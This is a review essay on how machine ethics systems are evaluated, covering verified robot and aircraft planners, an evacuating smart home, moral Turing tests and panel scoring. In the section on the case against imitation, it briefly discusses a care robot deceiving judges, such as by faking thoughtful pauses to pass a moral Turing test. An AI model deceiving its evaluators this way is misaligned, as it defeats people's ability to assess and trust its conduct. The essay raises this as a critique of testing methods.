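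*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) discusses a related robot. Its planner suggests points where the robot could intercept a person walking towards danger, and a separate program ranks these suggestions by Asimov's laws. The researchers checked the ranking program on its own with two or three tasks, trying every way in which one task could be better than, worse than or equal to another. They proved, for instance, that if the program chose a task that violated the third law, every other option violated the first or the second.

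Dennis and Fisher say that this did not validate the preferences. Asimov's second law requires the robot to obey humans unless this would harm someone, and it outranks the robot's own survival. If a bored passer-by ordered the robot to drive into the hole, and this endangered nobody, the laws would require it to obey, and a successful proof would only make that result more certain.

### A robot for patients and carers

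Ronald Arkin first developed an *ethical governor* for autonomous weapons. An ethical governor is a program that checks another system's proposed actions. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, Arkin's governor vetoes an attack that would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. If the attack is allowed, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage.

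The case studies supplied the necessary facts about each situation in advance. Arkin and colleagues called it a "major assumption" that a weapon could identify its targets accurately despite the fog of war. This assumption leaves out much of the ethical difficulty, because a governor that never approves an attack on a person labelled "civilian" can still kill civilians if another program mislabels them "combatant". Nallur also found no experiments that showed how well such robots chose between several actions in difficult situations.

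Jaeeun Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for a robot that intervenes in conversations between carers and patients with Parkinson's disease. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers may miss non-verbal signs of how patients feel, and the relationship can suffer. The robot turns cues such as a raised voice into logical statements, compares them with rules drawn from the medical literature, and responds with speech or a gesture. When several rules apply at once, it can prioritize the patient's safety.

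This robot at least used some real cues, and other people judged its behaviour. In their 2020 reviews, Tolmeijer and colleagues list it as tested against lay judgements, and Nallur credits it with a user study. But Nallur does not say who took part, how many there were, or what they rated, so it is unclear what the study can support. A patient might feel humiliated when a robot tells him to calm down, while an onlooker might find the robot polite. If the judges were not patients or carers, their approval would be evidence of how the behaviour looks to outsiders.

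Even if patients judged the robot favourably, that would not show whether it improves their care. The robot is meant to protect a relationship that may last for years, and the four short scenarios cannot show what happens after many interruptions.

### Proofs about an unmanned aircraft

The aircraft planner that Nallur reviewed has the most ambitious proof among these systems. Its designers had described a prototype three years earlier. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that the aircraft's normal plans are ethical and follow the rules of the air. If no normal plan applies, or those it has tried fail, the aircraft requests new ones from an external planner. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each plan may violate, each with a numerical rank that is higher for more serious violations. The aircraft compares the plans on the most serious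 concerns first and uses the less serious ones to break ties.

Dennis and colleagues tried three emergencies, which they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot:

- The aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a manned aircraft is crossing ahead.
- An unknown aircraft approaches head on and does not get out of the way.
- The aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land.

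In the last case, the choices are a field with power lines, a field with people, and an empty public road. The aircraft picks the road. The field with people is the worst choice because hitting people has rank 5. Landing on the road or among the power lines could damage critical infrastructure, which has rank 4, but landing among the power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground.

The verdict is sensible, but Dennis and colleagues wrote the available plans and the ethical concerns each one violates in advance for each emergency, so the program did not have to notice the people or estimate the chance of hitting them. The researchers also ignored how severely a plan violates a concern, so a tiny risk of grazing one person counts the same as near certainty of killing a crowd. To avoid either, the aircraft would choose a plan certain to destroy a power station.

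Dennis and colleagues proved properties only for the emergency with the unknown aircraft. The rules of the air require a right turn, which fails in this scenario. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. The model checker examined every order in which the system might have to try these plans, with the unknown aircraft appearing or disappearing at any point. They verified four properties, one for each ethical concern. Under each property, if the chosen plan violates the concern, every other untried plan violates either that concern or another that is at least as serious.

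These properties do not quite establish that the aircraft chooses the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed. Returning to base risks hitting another aircraft, while an emergency landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks a rule about flying below 500 feet. The policy favours returning to base, but an aircraft that chose the emergency landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues write that similar properties can establish that the aircraft always picks the best plan, but the four they print do not support their conclusion that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices".

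Another problem appears in the runway emergency. The aircraft can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or continue towards the manned aircraft. The ranks in the text of the paper are the reverse of those in the printed program:

| Plan | Concerns at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
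| Turn right | Own aircraft, a person | 1 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Continue | A manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The best plan is to turn left under the ranks in the text, but to drive into the manned aircraft under the ranks in the program and the paper's rule that higher ranks are worse. Dennis and colleagues report that their aircraft turned left, so the discrepancy may only be a misprint. But a proof that the aircraft follows its policy would not catch reversed ranks, because an aircraft with those ranks would still be following its policy when it caused the crash.

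The text also contains a less dramatic reversal. The general policy treats damage to property as less serious than damage to the aircraft, but the runway policy treats damage to the aircraft as less serious than damage to airport hardware. This does not affect which way the aircraft turns, but the order could matter in a different emergency, and the model checking does not require the designers to choose one.

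### How much a model checker can handle

The prototype's four proofs took between 21 and 25 seconds each on a desktop computer, and each examined 54 states of the model. Nallur reported that verifying four properties of the version published in 2016 took four days. Because the models differ, these times can't be used to work out how quickly verification time grows with a system's complexity. But verification that takes under two minutes for one small scenario may take days in a later version. Dennis and colleagues had described the question of scale as open.

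*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers full formal verification unrealistic for whole complex systems because of practical limits and because some parts are not symbolic, such as a neural network that recognises people in camera images. Programs that learn new ethical principles are also difficult to verify, because designers cannot check a principle before the program has learned it.

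Dennis and Fisher (2018) therefore propose separating the program that makes the ethical decision from the programs that supply the evidence. One program might estimate the risk to safety, another the risk to privacy, and a central program would weigh their estimates using explicit rules. Researchers could prove properties of the central program and test the others by experiment. This is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the whole robot will behave safely. For example, if the safety program misses one danger in twenty, a robot with verified rules will sometimes follow them correctly and still let someone get hurt.

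Some researchers check the rules for internal faults instead. Dyoub and Lisi translate a set of ethical rules into a network that a program can search for missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. Suppose one rule has a care robot call the doctor about any confused patient, and another forbids calls at night. The two conflict when a patient becomes confused at night. But a search for contradictions would not flag even a harmful rule such as "never call the doctor" if it were the only rule about calling. *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) also checks a prototype based on obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, and its experiments test whether the computation is feasible.

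### The house that would not evacuate

One way to address faulty specifications is to ask the people affected to review and approve the rules and priorities. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that shows why this may not be enough. If there is a fire at night, the house should turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Dennis and Fisher programmed it with the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means to a good end. The program was a new version of HERA, the software that had judged the lie to Mr. Smith.

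The designers gave people's safety a value of 10. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. They also described the causes and effects, none of which looks dangerous: the lights let people see, people who can see will leave when told to, and people who have left are safe.

But the house did not evacuate anyone. Turning on the lights was a small harm used as a means of getting people out, so the principle forbade it. Saving everyone would have had a total value of 9, but under the principle a good total cannot excuse a harmful means. Telling people to leave in the dark would not have helped, since they could not see the way out.

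In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, turning on the lights breaks another condition. The principle does not allow the house to intend anything with a negative value, and the house intends the lights to be on, which has a negative value. If a designer removed only the rule about harmful means, the house would still not turn on the lights.

During the day, people can see without the lights, so this obstacle disappears, and a demonstration with a daytime fire could have looked entirely successful. Dennis and Fisher had tried to verify that the house would evacuate people in any fire, day or night. They admit that they had not fully understood what the principle required, and argue that many other people would have missed the problem too, particularly those not trained to work out the consequences of logical rules.

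The designers could not agree on a solution when they first presented the software. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. People would then escape because of the light, with the electricity as only a side effect. This is reasonable, but it shows how much depends on small decisions about how to describe a situation, since the house saves people under only one of the two descriptions even though the electricity costs the same in both.

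Dennis and Fisher distinguish between proving that a program follows its ethical theory and proving that it does the right thing in particular situations, such as a fire. The house in this example followed the principle of double effect correctly but failed the requirement to evacuate. Checking such a requirement can therefore reveal that a theory, or the way someone encoded it, leads to unacceptable results.

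People still choose the standard that a system is checked against. Even a rule that seems obviously right, such as "Always evacuate if there is a fire", can be wrong in some cases, as when a small fire starts in an oven and the safest response is to keep its door closed, or when smoke fills the only staircase. If the designers overlook these cases, a proof that the house always evacuates people would also prove that it evacuates them when it should not.

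### Which checks found faults

The results support the idea that thorough checks reveal hidden faults, but only for some of the systems:

| System | What the researchers varied | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|
| E-puck robot | The number of stand-ins in danger | Saved neither of two in about 42% of runs |
| Grid model of the robot | Every possible sequence of moves | One human fell with a probability of 72% |
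| Aircraft prototype | The intruder's behaviour and which plans failed | None reported |
| Smart home | The time of day and other circumstances | Refused to evacuate in the dark |

The comparisons with ethicists and lay people were designed to measure agreement. A mismatch in such a test can come from a fault in the program, a mistake by the judge, or a reasonable disagreement. The failures of the e-puck and the smart home are easier to interpret because hardly anyone would defend letting both people fall or leaving a family in a burning house.

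The researchers also found these faults without realistic settings. A hole on a laboratory floor is as artificial as the Burning Room, and the smart home existed only as a few logical formulas. The tests worked because the researchers judged success by a standard independent of the program's own scoring, and varied the situation in a way that could make the program fail that standard. A designer with a small budget can do this too, by testing the smart home at night as well as by day.

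Artificial settings are a more serious problem when a system succeeds. Dennis and Fisher found in 2018 that the case studies of the governors, GenEth and the aircraft either interpreted the situation in very simple ways or received the information in a convenient form. The aircraft's proof covers every order in which its plans might fail, but not the possibility that the planner mistakes a crowded field for an empty one.

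## Whose judgement should count as the right answer?

The e-puck robot clearly failed when it let both stand-ins for humans fall into the hole. Most moral behaviour is harder to assess. To decide whether a care robot was right to accept a patient's refusal to take her pills, a tester must rely on someone's judgement. The usual candidates are lay people, ethicists and the law.

### Lay people, ethicists and the law

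Lay people are worth asking because they will have to live with the machines. Researchers can also recruit them in large numbers and measure how widely they share a view. But Tolmeijer and colleagues cite substantial evidence that moral views differ between cultures, and people within a single country can be divided too, as they are in the United States over abortion and euthanasia. When the split is close, a program scored against the majority could pass or fail depending on which side happened to have a few more people in the sample. A widely shared view can also be wrong. When much of the world accepted slavery, a program tested against people's answers would have scored lower for objecting to it.

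Lay answers are a better standard for the narrower question of whether people will accept what a machine does. A care home has good reason to ask this before it buys a robot. But acceptance doesn't show that the robot is acting rightly, since residents might accept one that never reminds anyone of anything.

Ethicists offer some protection against a mistaken or self-serving majority. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that ethicists are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions, and that other researchers have questioned whether they are really experts. The disagreement is a weaker objection than it looks, because ethicists with opposing theories may still agree that the robot should call the doctor when a confused patient refuses insulin. The doubt about expertise is more serious, because colleagues can check a doctor's diagnoses against what later happened to the patients,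 but an ethicist has no comparable record of being right.

The experts' field also matters. An ethicist who has studied autonomy in depth may know very little about what happens to someone who misses two doses of insulin. In many cases where a patient on a ward refuses treatment, an experienced nurse is probably the better judge.

The law has the advantage of being public, and people who dislike a law often still accept that it settles what others may do to them. But it does not cover most questions of daily conduct. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of lying, which is legal in most contexts, although people would be outraged if supposedly moral machines deceived them all the time. The robot that told Mr. Smith it would go to the junkyard might well have broken no law. A tester can therefore use the law to rule out some actions, but seldom to decide which of the rest is best. The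 law can also be as wrong as public opinion, since slavery was legal in many of the places where people approved of it.

These standards can conflict. Suppose most relatives approve of hiding heart medicine in a patient's food, a panel of ethicists rejects it, and the law forbids it. A robot that refuses to hide the medicine would fail by the relatives' standard and pass by the other two. A tester who averaged the three results would conceal this disagreement, which the care home needs to know about.

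### Moral versions of the Turing test

In *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, which avoids choosing a standard. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge converses with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing. Nobody has to decide which answers are right, because the judges only have to say which ones came from a human.

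A machine that talks well about morality may not behave well, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a version of the test based on actions. The testers pair a description of something a human did in a morally significant situation with a description of something the machine did. They remove every detail that would reveal who acted, and the judge tries to pick out the machine. But a machine could fail this version by consistently behaving better than people, for example by staying patient after repeated refusals.

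They therefore suggested a *comparative* moral Turing test. Judges see the same kind of pairs but say whether one agent acted less morally than the other. The machine passes if judges do not rate it less moral than the human. This removes the penalty for behaving better than the human, but it brings back the problem that the original test avoided, because judges now have to apply their own moral standards.

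Whether a machine passes also depends on which human it is compared with. Acting no worse than a nurse at the end of a double shift is easier than matching her at her best. If the judges give an overall verdict, a machine that is kinder than the nurse in 99 cases might pass even if it leaves the hundredth patient without help in an emergency.

The Andersons' *ethical Turing test* counts how often a machine's choices match an ethicist's, so the ethicist's answers count as correct. Despite its name, the test has little to do with imitation, because nobody tries to guess who is the machine.

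| Test | The machine passes if | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Turing test | Judges cannot tell it from a human | It talks about morality, or acts, much as people do |
| Comparative version | Judges do not rate it as less moral than a human | Its conduct looks at least as good to those judges |
| Ethical Turing test | It makes the same choice as an ethicist in a significant number of dilemmas | It agrees with that ethicist more than chance would explain |

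The number of trials affects these tests in opposite ways. In the ethical Turing test, the machine has to match the ethicist often enough to rule out guessing. With 20 dilemmas and two options in each, a program that guessed would get at least 15 matches in only about 2% of attempts, so 15 matches would be good evidence that the machine was not guessing. It would still disagree with the ethicist on a quarter of the dilemmas. To find out whether that is a lot, the testers could give the same dilemmas to a second ethicist. If she matched the first on 16 of them, the machine would agree with the first ethicist almost as often as the second ethicist did.

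A machine can pass the original moral Turing test simply because the trial had too few judges. Suppose judges can identify the machine 60% of the time. If 20 judges make one guess each, and the testers require 15 correct guesses as evidence that the judges did better than chance, the machine will still pass in about 87% of such trials. With 300 judges and a similar standard of evidence, it would pass in only about 3%.

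*The Turing triage test*, a similarly named proposal, is instead about whether a machine has moral standing comparable to a human's, so that choosing between saving it and saving a person would be a real dilemma.

### The case against imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that imitation is a poor basis for evaluating a machine's ethics, even when judges consider actions instead of conversation. They think such tests are vulnerable to deception, inadequate reasoning, and moral performance below what the machine could achieve.

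A care robot could illustrate all three problems. It could deceive the judges by pausing before hard questions, as a thoughtful person might, without using the pause to consider anything. Its reasoning could be inadequate if it decided when to call the nurse based on the time of day instead of how sick the patient was. And if it could remember every patient's medicines perfectly, it might have to forget some to pass as human. The comparative test deals with only the last of these problems.

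Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, add that the versions of the test focus on conversation, whereas morality is mainly about how people act. This is a good objection to the original test, because a con artist can talk convincingly about honesty. It applies less well to the version that uses descriptions of actual deeds, although the person who writes the descriptions still decides which details the judges see.

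Einar Duenger Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), where he argues that passing it is sufficient to show that a machine acts morally. If passing is sufficient but not necessary, a machine that fails because it behaves better than people does not refute his claim. A deceptive machine is still a problem, because it might pass the test without acting morally anywhere else. Diane Proudfoot responded to Bohn the same year, and he replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025), so philosophers have not settled the matter.

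Arnold and Scheutz prefer *verification*. They want designers to build machines with transparent, accountable reasoning and explicit norms behind each decision, so that people can reliably predict how the machines will perform. For the care robot, this would mean reading the rule on refusals and checking that the robot follows it, rather than asking whether it behaves like a nurse. Scheutz has an interest in this approach, since he co-designed the robot that declines instructions when it infers that obeying would harm it. Still, verification directly addresses deception and bad reasoning, because an inspector can see which considerations led to a decision.

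### Who writes the norms?

The best reply to Arnold and Scheutz is that norms also need a source of moral authority. Suppose one hospital's robot calls the doctor whenever the risk of serious harm from a missed dose exceeds 1%, and another hospital's robot does so only above 10%. Engineers could verify that each robot follows its rule, but if a patient's risk is 5%, only the first will call, and the verification doesn't show which robot is right.

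Dyoub and Lisi, who search sets of ethical rules for internal faults, have the same difficulty, because human experts wrote the rules by hand in the version they implemented. They suggest that designers could develop ethical guidelines by consulting ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, technologists and the people who will benefit from the machine. This is sensible, but it relies on the same authorities (lay people, ethicists and the law) to set the rules instead of to judge the results. Designers still have to decide what to do when those authorities disagree.

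Verification still makes the disagreement easier to see. A patients' group can read that the second hospital's limit is 10% and object before anyone is harmed. If the hospital published only the robot's score on a moral Turing test, the group would have no specific decision to object to.

But people cannot always predict what a rule will lead to, as the designers of the smart home found. They recognised their mistake because they had a firm view about a particular case, a fire in the dark. Testers therefore need judgements about cases even when they can inspect the rules, and the two checks work best together.

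### What happened when people compared the answers

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by humans and by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The participants first rated the quality of the evaluations without knowing their source, and then said whether they thought a human or a computer had written each one.

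They rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above the humans' on almost every dimension, which would count as a pass in a comparative test. But they also identified the source significantly more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the original kind of test. Aharoni and colleagues allow for other explanations, but suggest that GPT-4's answers may have been recognisable because they seemed better than the humans', as Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) instead attributes the recognition to the lower emotional engagement of the model's answers.

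The same paper describes a 2025 experiment with a later model, GPT-4o. Participants rated its moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of both a representative sample of Americans and an expert ethicist. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would compare, and are more useful as examples of what such experiments can measure.

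Both experiments measured how good an answer seemed to its readers, which depends partly on how well it was written. Language models write fluently, so an ethicist who reached a better conclusion in duller prose could easily have lost. The experiment with the ethicist also cannot settle whether lay people or ethicists should be the standard, because its judges were lay people. If they preferred the model, either it reasoned better or they failed to recognise the ethicist's better reasoning.

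There is also evidence that a machine's answer can change the reader's judgement. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment that asked people whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some participants received advice with an argument and others received it without one. The advice was labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. It influenced what people thought was right even when it gave no reasons.

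This is a problem for any test in which people grade a machine's moral answers. Someone who reads "do not sacrifice the one" may mark it as correct partly because reading it made her more likely to believe it. Testers can reduce the problem by asking for her own verdict before showing her the machine's answer.

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that many written dilemmas tell the reader what is morally relevant. In the first comparison, researchers gave six language models and 22 non-philosophers 12 written scenarios, each with the same five questions. Other participants then compared the responses. A further comparison brought in professional philosophers and used new scenarios designed to test whether the respondent notices what matters. This design is better for judging a care robot, because when a confused patient on the ward refuses, nobody tells the robot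 that the confusion is important. However, the 22 non-philosophers are a small group to represent human moral skill, and a model that does better than them might not do better than another 22.

Another way to compare people and machines is to have both rate the same acts. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* mentions a study in which the ratings of GPT-3.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.95 with those of humans. A correlation shows only how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can be high even when a machine is consistently too lenient. If people rated three acts at −3, −1 and 2, and a program rated them at −1, 1 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the program would have approved of the second act, which people condemned. Testers should therefore also report how often the machine's verdicts match people's.

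### Scoring the cases on which people agree

People can dispute any of these standards, but a moral machine can still be evaluated if they agree about the particular cases in the test. Two people who will never agree about euthanasia can easily agree that a robot should not give a patient someone else's medicine. If everyday settings contain as much agreement as Tolmeijer and colleagues expect, a tester can collect such cases and score a machine on those alone.

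Suppose three robots each handle eight refusals, and a panel of five people votes on whether the robot should call the doctor. The panel might consist of two nurses, a doctor, an ethicist and a former patient.

| Refusal | Votes to call | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill, first refusal | 0 of 5 | No call | No call | No call |
| Insulin, confused patient | 5 of 5 | Call | Call | Call |
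| Painkiller, pain has gone | 0 of 5 | No call | No call | No call |
| Heart medicine, patient is dizzy | 5 of 5 | Call | Call | Call |
| Antibiotic, patient vomits after each dose | 5 of 5 | Call | Call | No call |
| Sleeping pill, patient already drowsy | 0 of 5 | No call | No call | No call |
| Antidepressant, lucid patient, third day | 3 of 5 | Call | No call | Call |
| Blood-pressure pill, lucid patient, second refusal | 2 of 5 | No call | Call | No call |

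If the tester treats the majority as correct in every case, Robot A scores 8, Robot C scores 7 and Robot B scores 6. Robot C ranks above Robot B even though Robot C made the only choice that the whole panel rejected. Two changed votes could also change the order. If one member switched sides on the antidepressant and another on the blood-pressure pill, Robot B would have a perfect score and Robot A would drop to 6.

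On the six unanimous cases, Robots A and B both score 6 and Robot C scores 5. This result shows a fault that Robot C's designers should correct, and it does not depend on a single vote in a close decision.

It does not help anyone choose between Robots A and B, which behave differently with both lucid patients. If a quarter of all refusals are like these, as in the example, a ward with 40 refusals a day will have ten that the test left out. The robot still has to do something in each case, even if it only waits for a nurse. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that keeping machines from acting until people agree on the ethics means giving up the machines' benefits, which for self-driving cars might include preventing many accidents.

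The tester also has to decide how much agreement is enough. Suppose 95% of all suitable judges would give the same answer to a case. Five judges picked at random would be unanimous about 77% of the time, but 20 would be unanimous only about 36% of the time, so requiring unanimity from a large panel would exclude many good cases. A small panel, however, can make a disputed case look settled. If judges in general are split 80 to 20, five of them will still all agree about a third of the time. A panel of 20 or more with a threshold of, say, 90% would be a reasonable compromise.

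A larger panel does not help if its members are too similar. Twenty nurses trained at the same hospital may agree because they learned the same routine, and patients or nurses from another country might see the case differently. A unanimous panel can also be wrong, though this is less of a worry for a refused vitamin pill than for a question where the panel's members have something to gain.

The contested cases can still be useful if the tester doesn't force a right answer on them. She can publish what each robot did alongside how the panel voted. A care home can then see that Robot A calls the doctor about the antidepressant and Robot B doesn't, and choose the robot whose behaviour it is prepared to defend. The tester can also run checks that don't need a right answer, such as whether the robot acts the same way when only the patient's name changes, and whether it tells the nurse that reasonable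 people disagree about the decision.

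## Why did one system's results rarely build on another's?

Designers of machine ethics systems usually wrote their own test cases and chose their own standard of success, and they seldom tried their systems on each other's cases. As a result, the papers don't show whether later systems work better than earlier ones. For example, a panel's votes on eight refusals can reveal a fault in one of three robots, but they help other designers only if those designers test their own robots on the same refusals.

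### What cumulative progress would look like

Progress is cumulative when researchers start from what others have established. Suppose a team publishes a care robot's code with 100 patient refusals and the response a panel agreed on for each. The robot gets 80 right. Another team runs the code, finds that most of the errors involve patients who say "later", changes how the program handles that word, and gets 91 right. A third team adds 50 refusals by patients with dementia, and both programs do badly on them. Anyone can now see what has improved, by how much, and what still needs work.

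This example combines a shared task, a comparison with an earlier system, reused code, and a known failure that the next design repairs. Teams can have some of these without the others, for example by testing entirely different programs on the same refusals, or by reusing a program for a new purpose without comparing it with anything. The shared task and the comparison matter most, because without them nobody can show that a repair worked.

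Borrowing an idea provides less continuity than building on earlier results. Several medical programs use Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm. These principles give the programs' designers a common vocabulary, but a team can adopt them without learning how well any earlier program applied them.

### Whitley's theory of scientific fields

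Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that machine ethics had no benchmarks for checking whether a system works correctly. Researchers had no specific tasks to implement, did not agree on the correct output, and had few data sets. This describes the problem well but explains less than it seems to, because shared tasks are part of cumulative progress, and their absence is nearly the same thing as the problem to be explained. Somebody could have written a hundred refusals as test cases in 2006, and other teams could have adopted them.

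For a deeper explanation, Tolmeijer and colleagues use a scheme from Richard Whitley, a sociologist who compared how scientific fields are organised. Two of its four dimensions concern uncertainty about the work, and the other two concern how much researchers depend on one another.

| Dimension | Meaning | Rating for machine ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | How much methods, and interpretations of results, vary | High |
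| Strategic task uncertainty | How differently researchers value the field's problems | High |
| Strategic dependence | How much researchers rely on their peers for validation and reputation | High |
| Functional dependence | How much researchers rely on one another's results and on costly resources | Medium |

High technical uncertainty means, for instance, that one team might check a care robot with a mathematical proof while another asks a panel of nurses, and neither would know how to interpret the other's result. High strategic uncertainty means that the teams may not agree on which problem is worth solving. One might want a better logic for expressing duties, while the other wants a robot that patients will accept.

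Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that machine ethics is what Whitley called a *polycentric oligarchy*, a field in which scholars within each cluster confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with clusters that hold very different views. Tolmeijer and colleagues name three possible clusters: researchers who study norms in groups of software agents, those who translate ethical theories into logic, and those who train programs by machine learning. If a machine-learning team's reviewers and readers all work on machine learning too, they are unlikely to ask how its program compares with one based on logic.

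This is plausible but mostly a judgement. The reviewers classified each paper's method, input and evaluation, but they do not report measuring the four dimensions, and they say only that the clusters can be detected "at first glance". Of the three logic papers among their seven examples, two come from the same team. They also report no analysis of who cites whom. There is some evidence of contact between the clusters, since Cake or Death appears both in work on machines that learn their values and in the paper on HERA, a logic-based system.

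A citation count could test the idea. Suppose 60% of the papers in the sample use logic. If 65% of those papers' references to other machine ethics systems were to logic-based ones, the researchers using logic would hardly be isolated, because 65% is close to logic's share of the sample. A figure of 95% would suggest that they were isolated.

The ratings are also slightly inconsistent. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that the field scores highly on all four dimensions, but they rate functional dependence as medium. They reason that anyone with a computer can contribute, while researchers still depend heavily on the results of others. The second claim is hard to accept. Researchers who depended heavily on one another's results would have had to reuse them, but the Andersons could build W.D. from a philosopher's list of duties and a weighted sum, without using any earlier program's results.

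A lower rating would make Whitley's theory more useful here. Researchers who can publish a new system without using an old one gain little from spending months reproducing another team's program. This would explain why even teams with similar interests seldom compared their systems, although the review contains no direct evidence about what researchers were rewarded for.

### Code, inputs, venues and numbers

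The simplest practical obstacle is missing code, because if outsiders have to rebuild an earlier program, a poor result might come from mistakes in their version. Publishing software seems to help, though HERA is only one example. Its designers put it online, and a new version later ran the smart home that refused to evacuate people in the dark. Access to code is not always enough, however. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could presumably have obtained the robot's original consequence engine, but they wrote a new one so that their model checker could examine it.

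Even a published program may be unable to read another program's cases. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, about 36% of the systems take cases written in logic, 34% take real or simulated sensor data, 30% take natural or structured language, and 21% take numbers, with some taking more than one kind. If a team published its refusals in plain English, most other teams would have to translate them by hand, and two translators might describe the same patient differently.

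Dyoub and Lisi, for example, adapted their case study from the paper on the Andersons' MedEthEx. When a patient refuses treatment, MedEthEx advises either trying again or accepting the refusal. Dyoub and Lisi's program calculates the risk of harm from two numbers between 0 and 10, one for how severe the illness is and one for the patient's mental condition. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high.

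MedEthEx advised the nurse to try again with the patient who refused a life-saving antibiotic, because he might not understand what refusing meant. If he is severely ill but in good mental condition, Dyoub and Lisi's rules give a medium risk, so their robot would try again later. Both programs lead to another attempt, but MedEthEx does not specify whether to make it now or later, and Dyoub and Lisi's program has no separate input for whether the patient understands what he is refusing. Dyoub and Lisi do not report comparing the two on all of MedEthEx's cases, which would require inventing a severity and a mental condition for each patient.

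Papers on machine ethics also appeared in scattered venues. The consequence-engine robots were described at a robotics conference in 2014 and in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2018, while the Andersons presented much of their work at conferences on artificial intelligence. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not count the venues, but their database search missed about a quarter of the papers they eventually included. A designer who ran a quick search for earlier systems would probably have missed more.

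This may overstate the effect of scattered publication, because the search also required the word "implementation", which a relevant paper might not contain. Designers could also have found the remaining papers by following up related work, as the reviewers did. Scattered publication makes earlier work harder to find, but it does not explain why a designer who has found that work does not use it.

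The field was also small, and the review's sample averages about two papers a year. Only two of the 50 entries in the review's table are about cars and two are military, so a designer in either area had almost nothing to compare a new system with. The true numbers must be somewhat higher, because the selection criteria were strict. Size is a weaker explanation for medicine and home care, which have eight entries. Three of these systems, by different teams, combine biomedical principles with experts' judgements, so their designers had a reason to compare them and a natural way to do it.

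### Different aims

Researchers may also have built these systems for such different reasons that a common test would have made little sense to them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) gives direct evidence of these differences. Its eight authors include the Andersons and Alan Winfield, and most of them answer the critics separately. The paper describes machine ethicists as "not unified in their research approach and goals" and as agreeing only that the research is worthwhile.

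Winfield treats the work as a scientific question about whether anyone can model moral behaviour on a computer, even in principle. He is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. The Andersons want to develop and deploy principles that ensure autonomous machines behave ethically. Adam Poulsen wants care robots that adapt to each patient's values within fixed safety limits, and he does not think standard ethical theories are the best way to program them.

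These aims affect what counts as a good result. When two stand-ins for people headed for the hole, Winfield's robot often hesitated and saved neither. Someone who wants to use the robot would see this as a fault to repair. Winfield also saw it as a finding, and he concludes from the experiments that it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. A researcher who wants to model human judgement would ask whether people hesitate in the same way.

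Poulsen, the Andersons and the philosopher Erica Neely also disagree about a single case. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), the critics they were answering, asked in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. Poulsen holds that wellbeing should always come before pleasure. The Andersons would weigh the person's autonomy against possible harm, and if the doctor had asked to hear about heavy drinking, their robot would contact the doctor and not bring the wine. Neely thinks the answer depends largely on what the robot is for. A care robot should probably refuse, because the person accepted some paternalism by agreeing to have it, but a robot that merely serves as an extra pair of hands should fetch the glass. For a dying patient in palliative care, the damage to his health would probably matter less than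 his enjoyment.

One robot could therefore bring the wine while another refused and called the doctor, and each could pass its own designers' test. But a fuller description of the case would remove part of this disagreement. If a benchmark stated that the robot works in palliative care and that the doctor has given no instructions about alcohol, the Andersons and Neely might well agree. Researchers with different aims can also share data. One team could use a hundred refusals to measure how often its robot follows a principle, and another could use the same refusals to measure how often its robot matches what nurses do.

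Different aims best explain why the field as a whole never settled on a common task, but they do not explain why teams working on the same kind of medical case did not compare their programs. Those teams were more likely held back by incompatible inputs, missing code and the lack of any reward for reproducing old results.

### Systems that had successors

Not every system was a dead end, as these examples show:

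| Later work | Earlier work | What it took over | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified consequence engine, 2015 | Robot at the hole, 2014 | The scenario and the engine's design | One in common |
| EthEl, 2008 | MedEthEx, 2006 | An interpretation of medical duties | Yes |
| Mediator for Parkinson's patients, 2017 | Governor for weapons, 2007 | The rule-based design | One in common |
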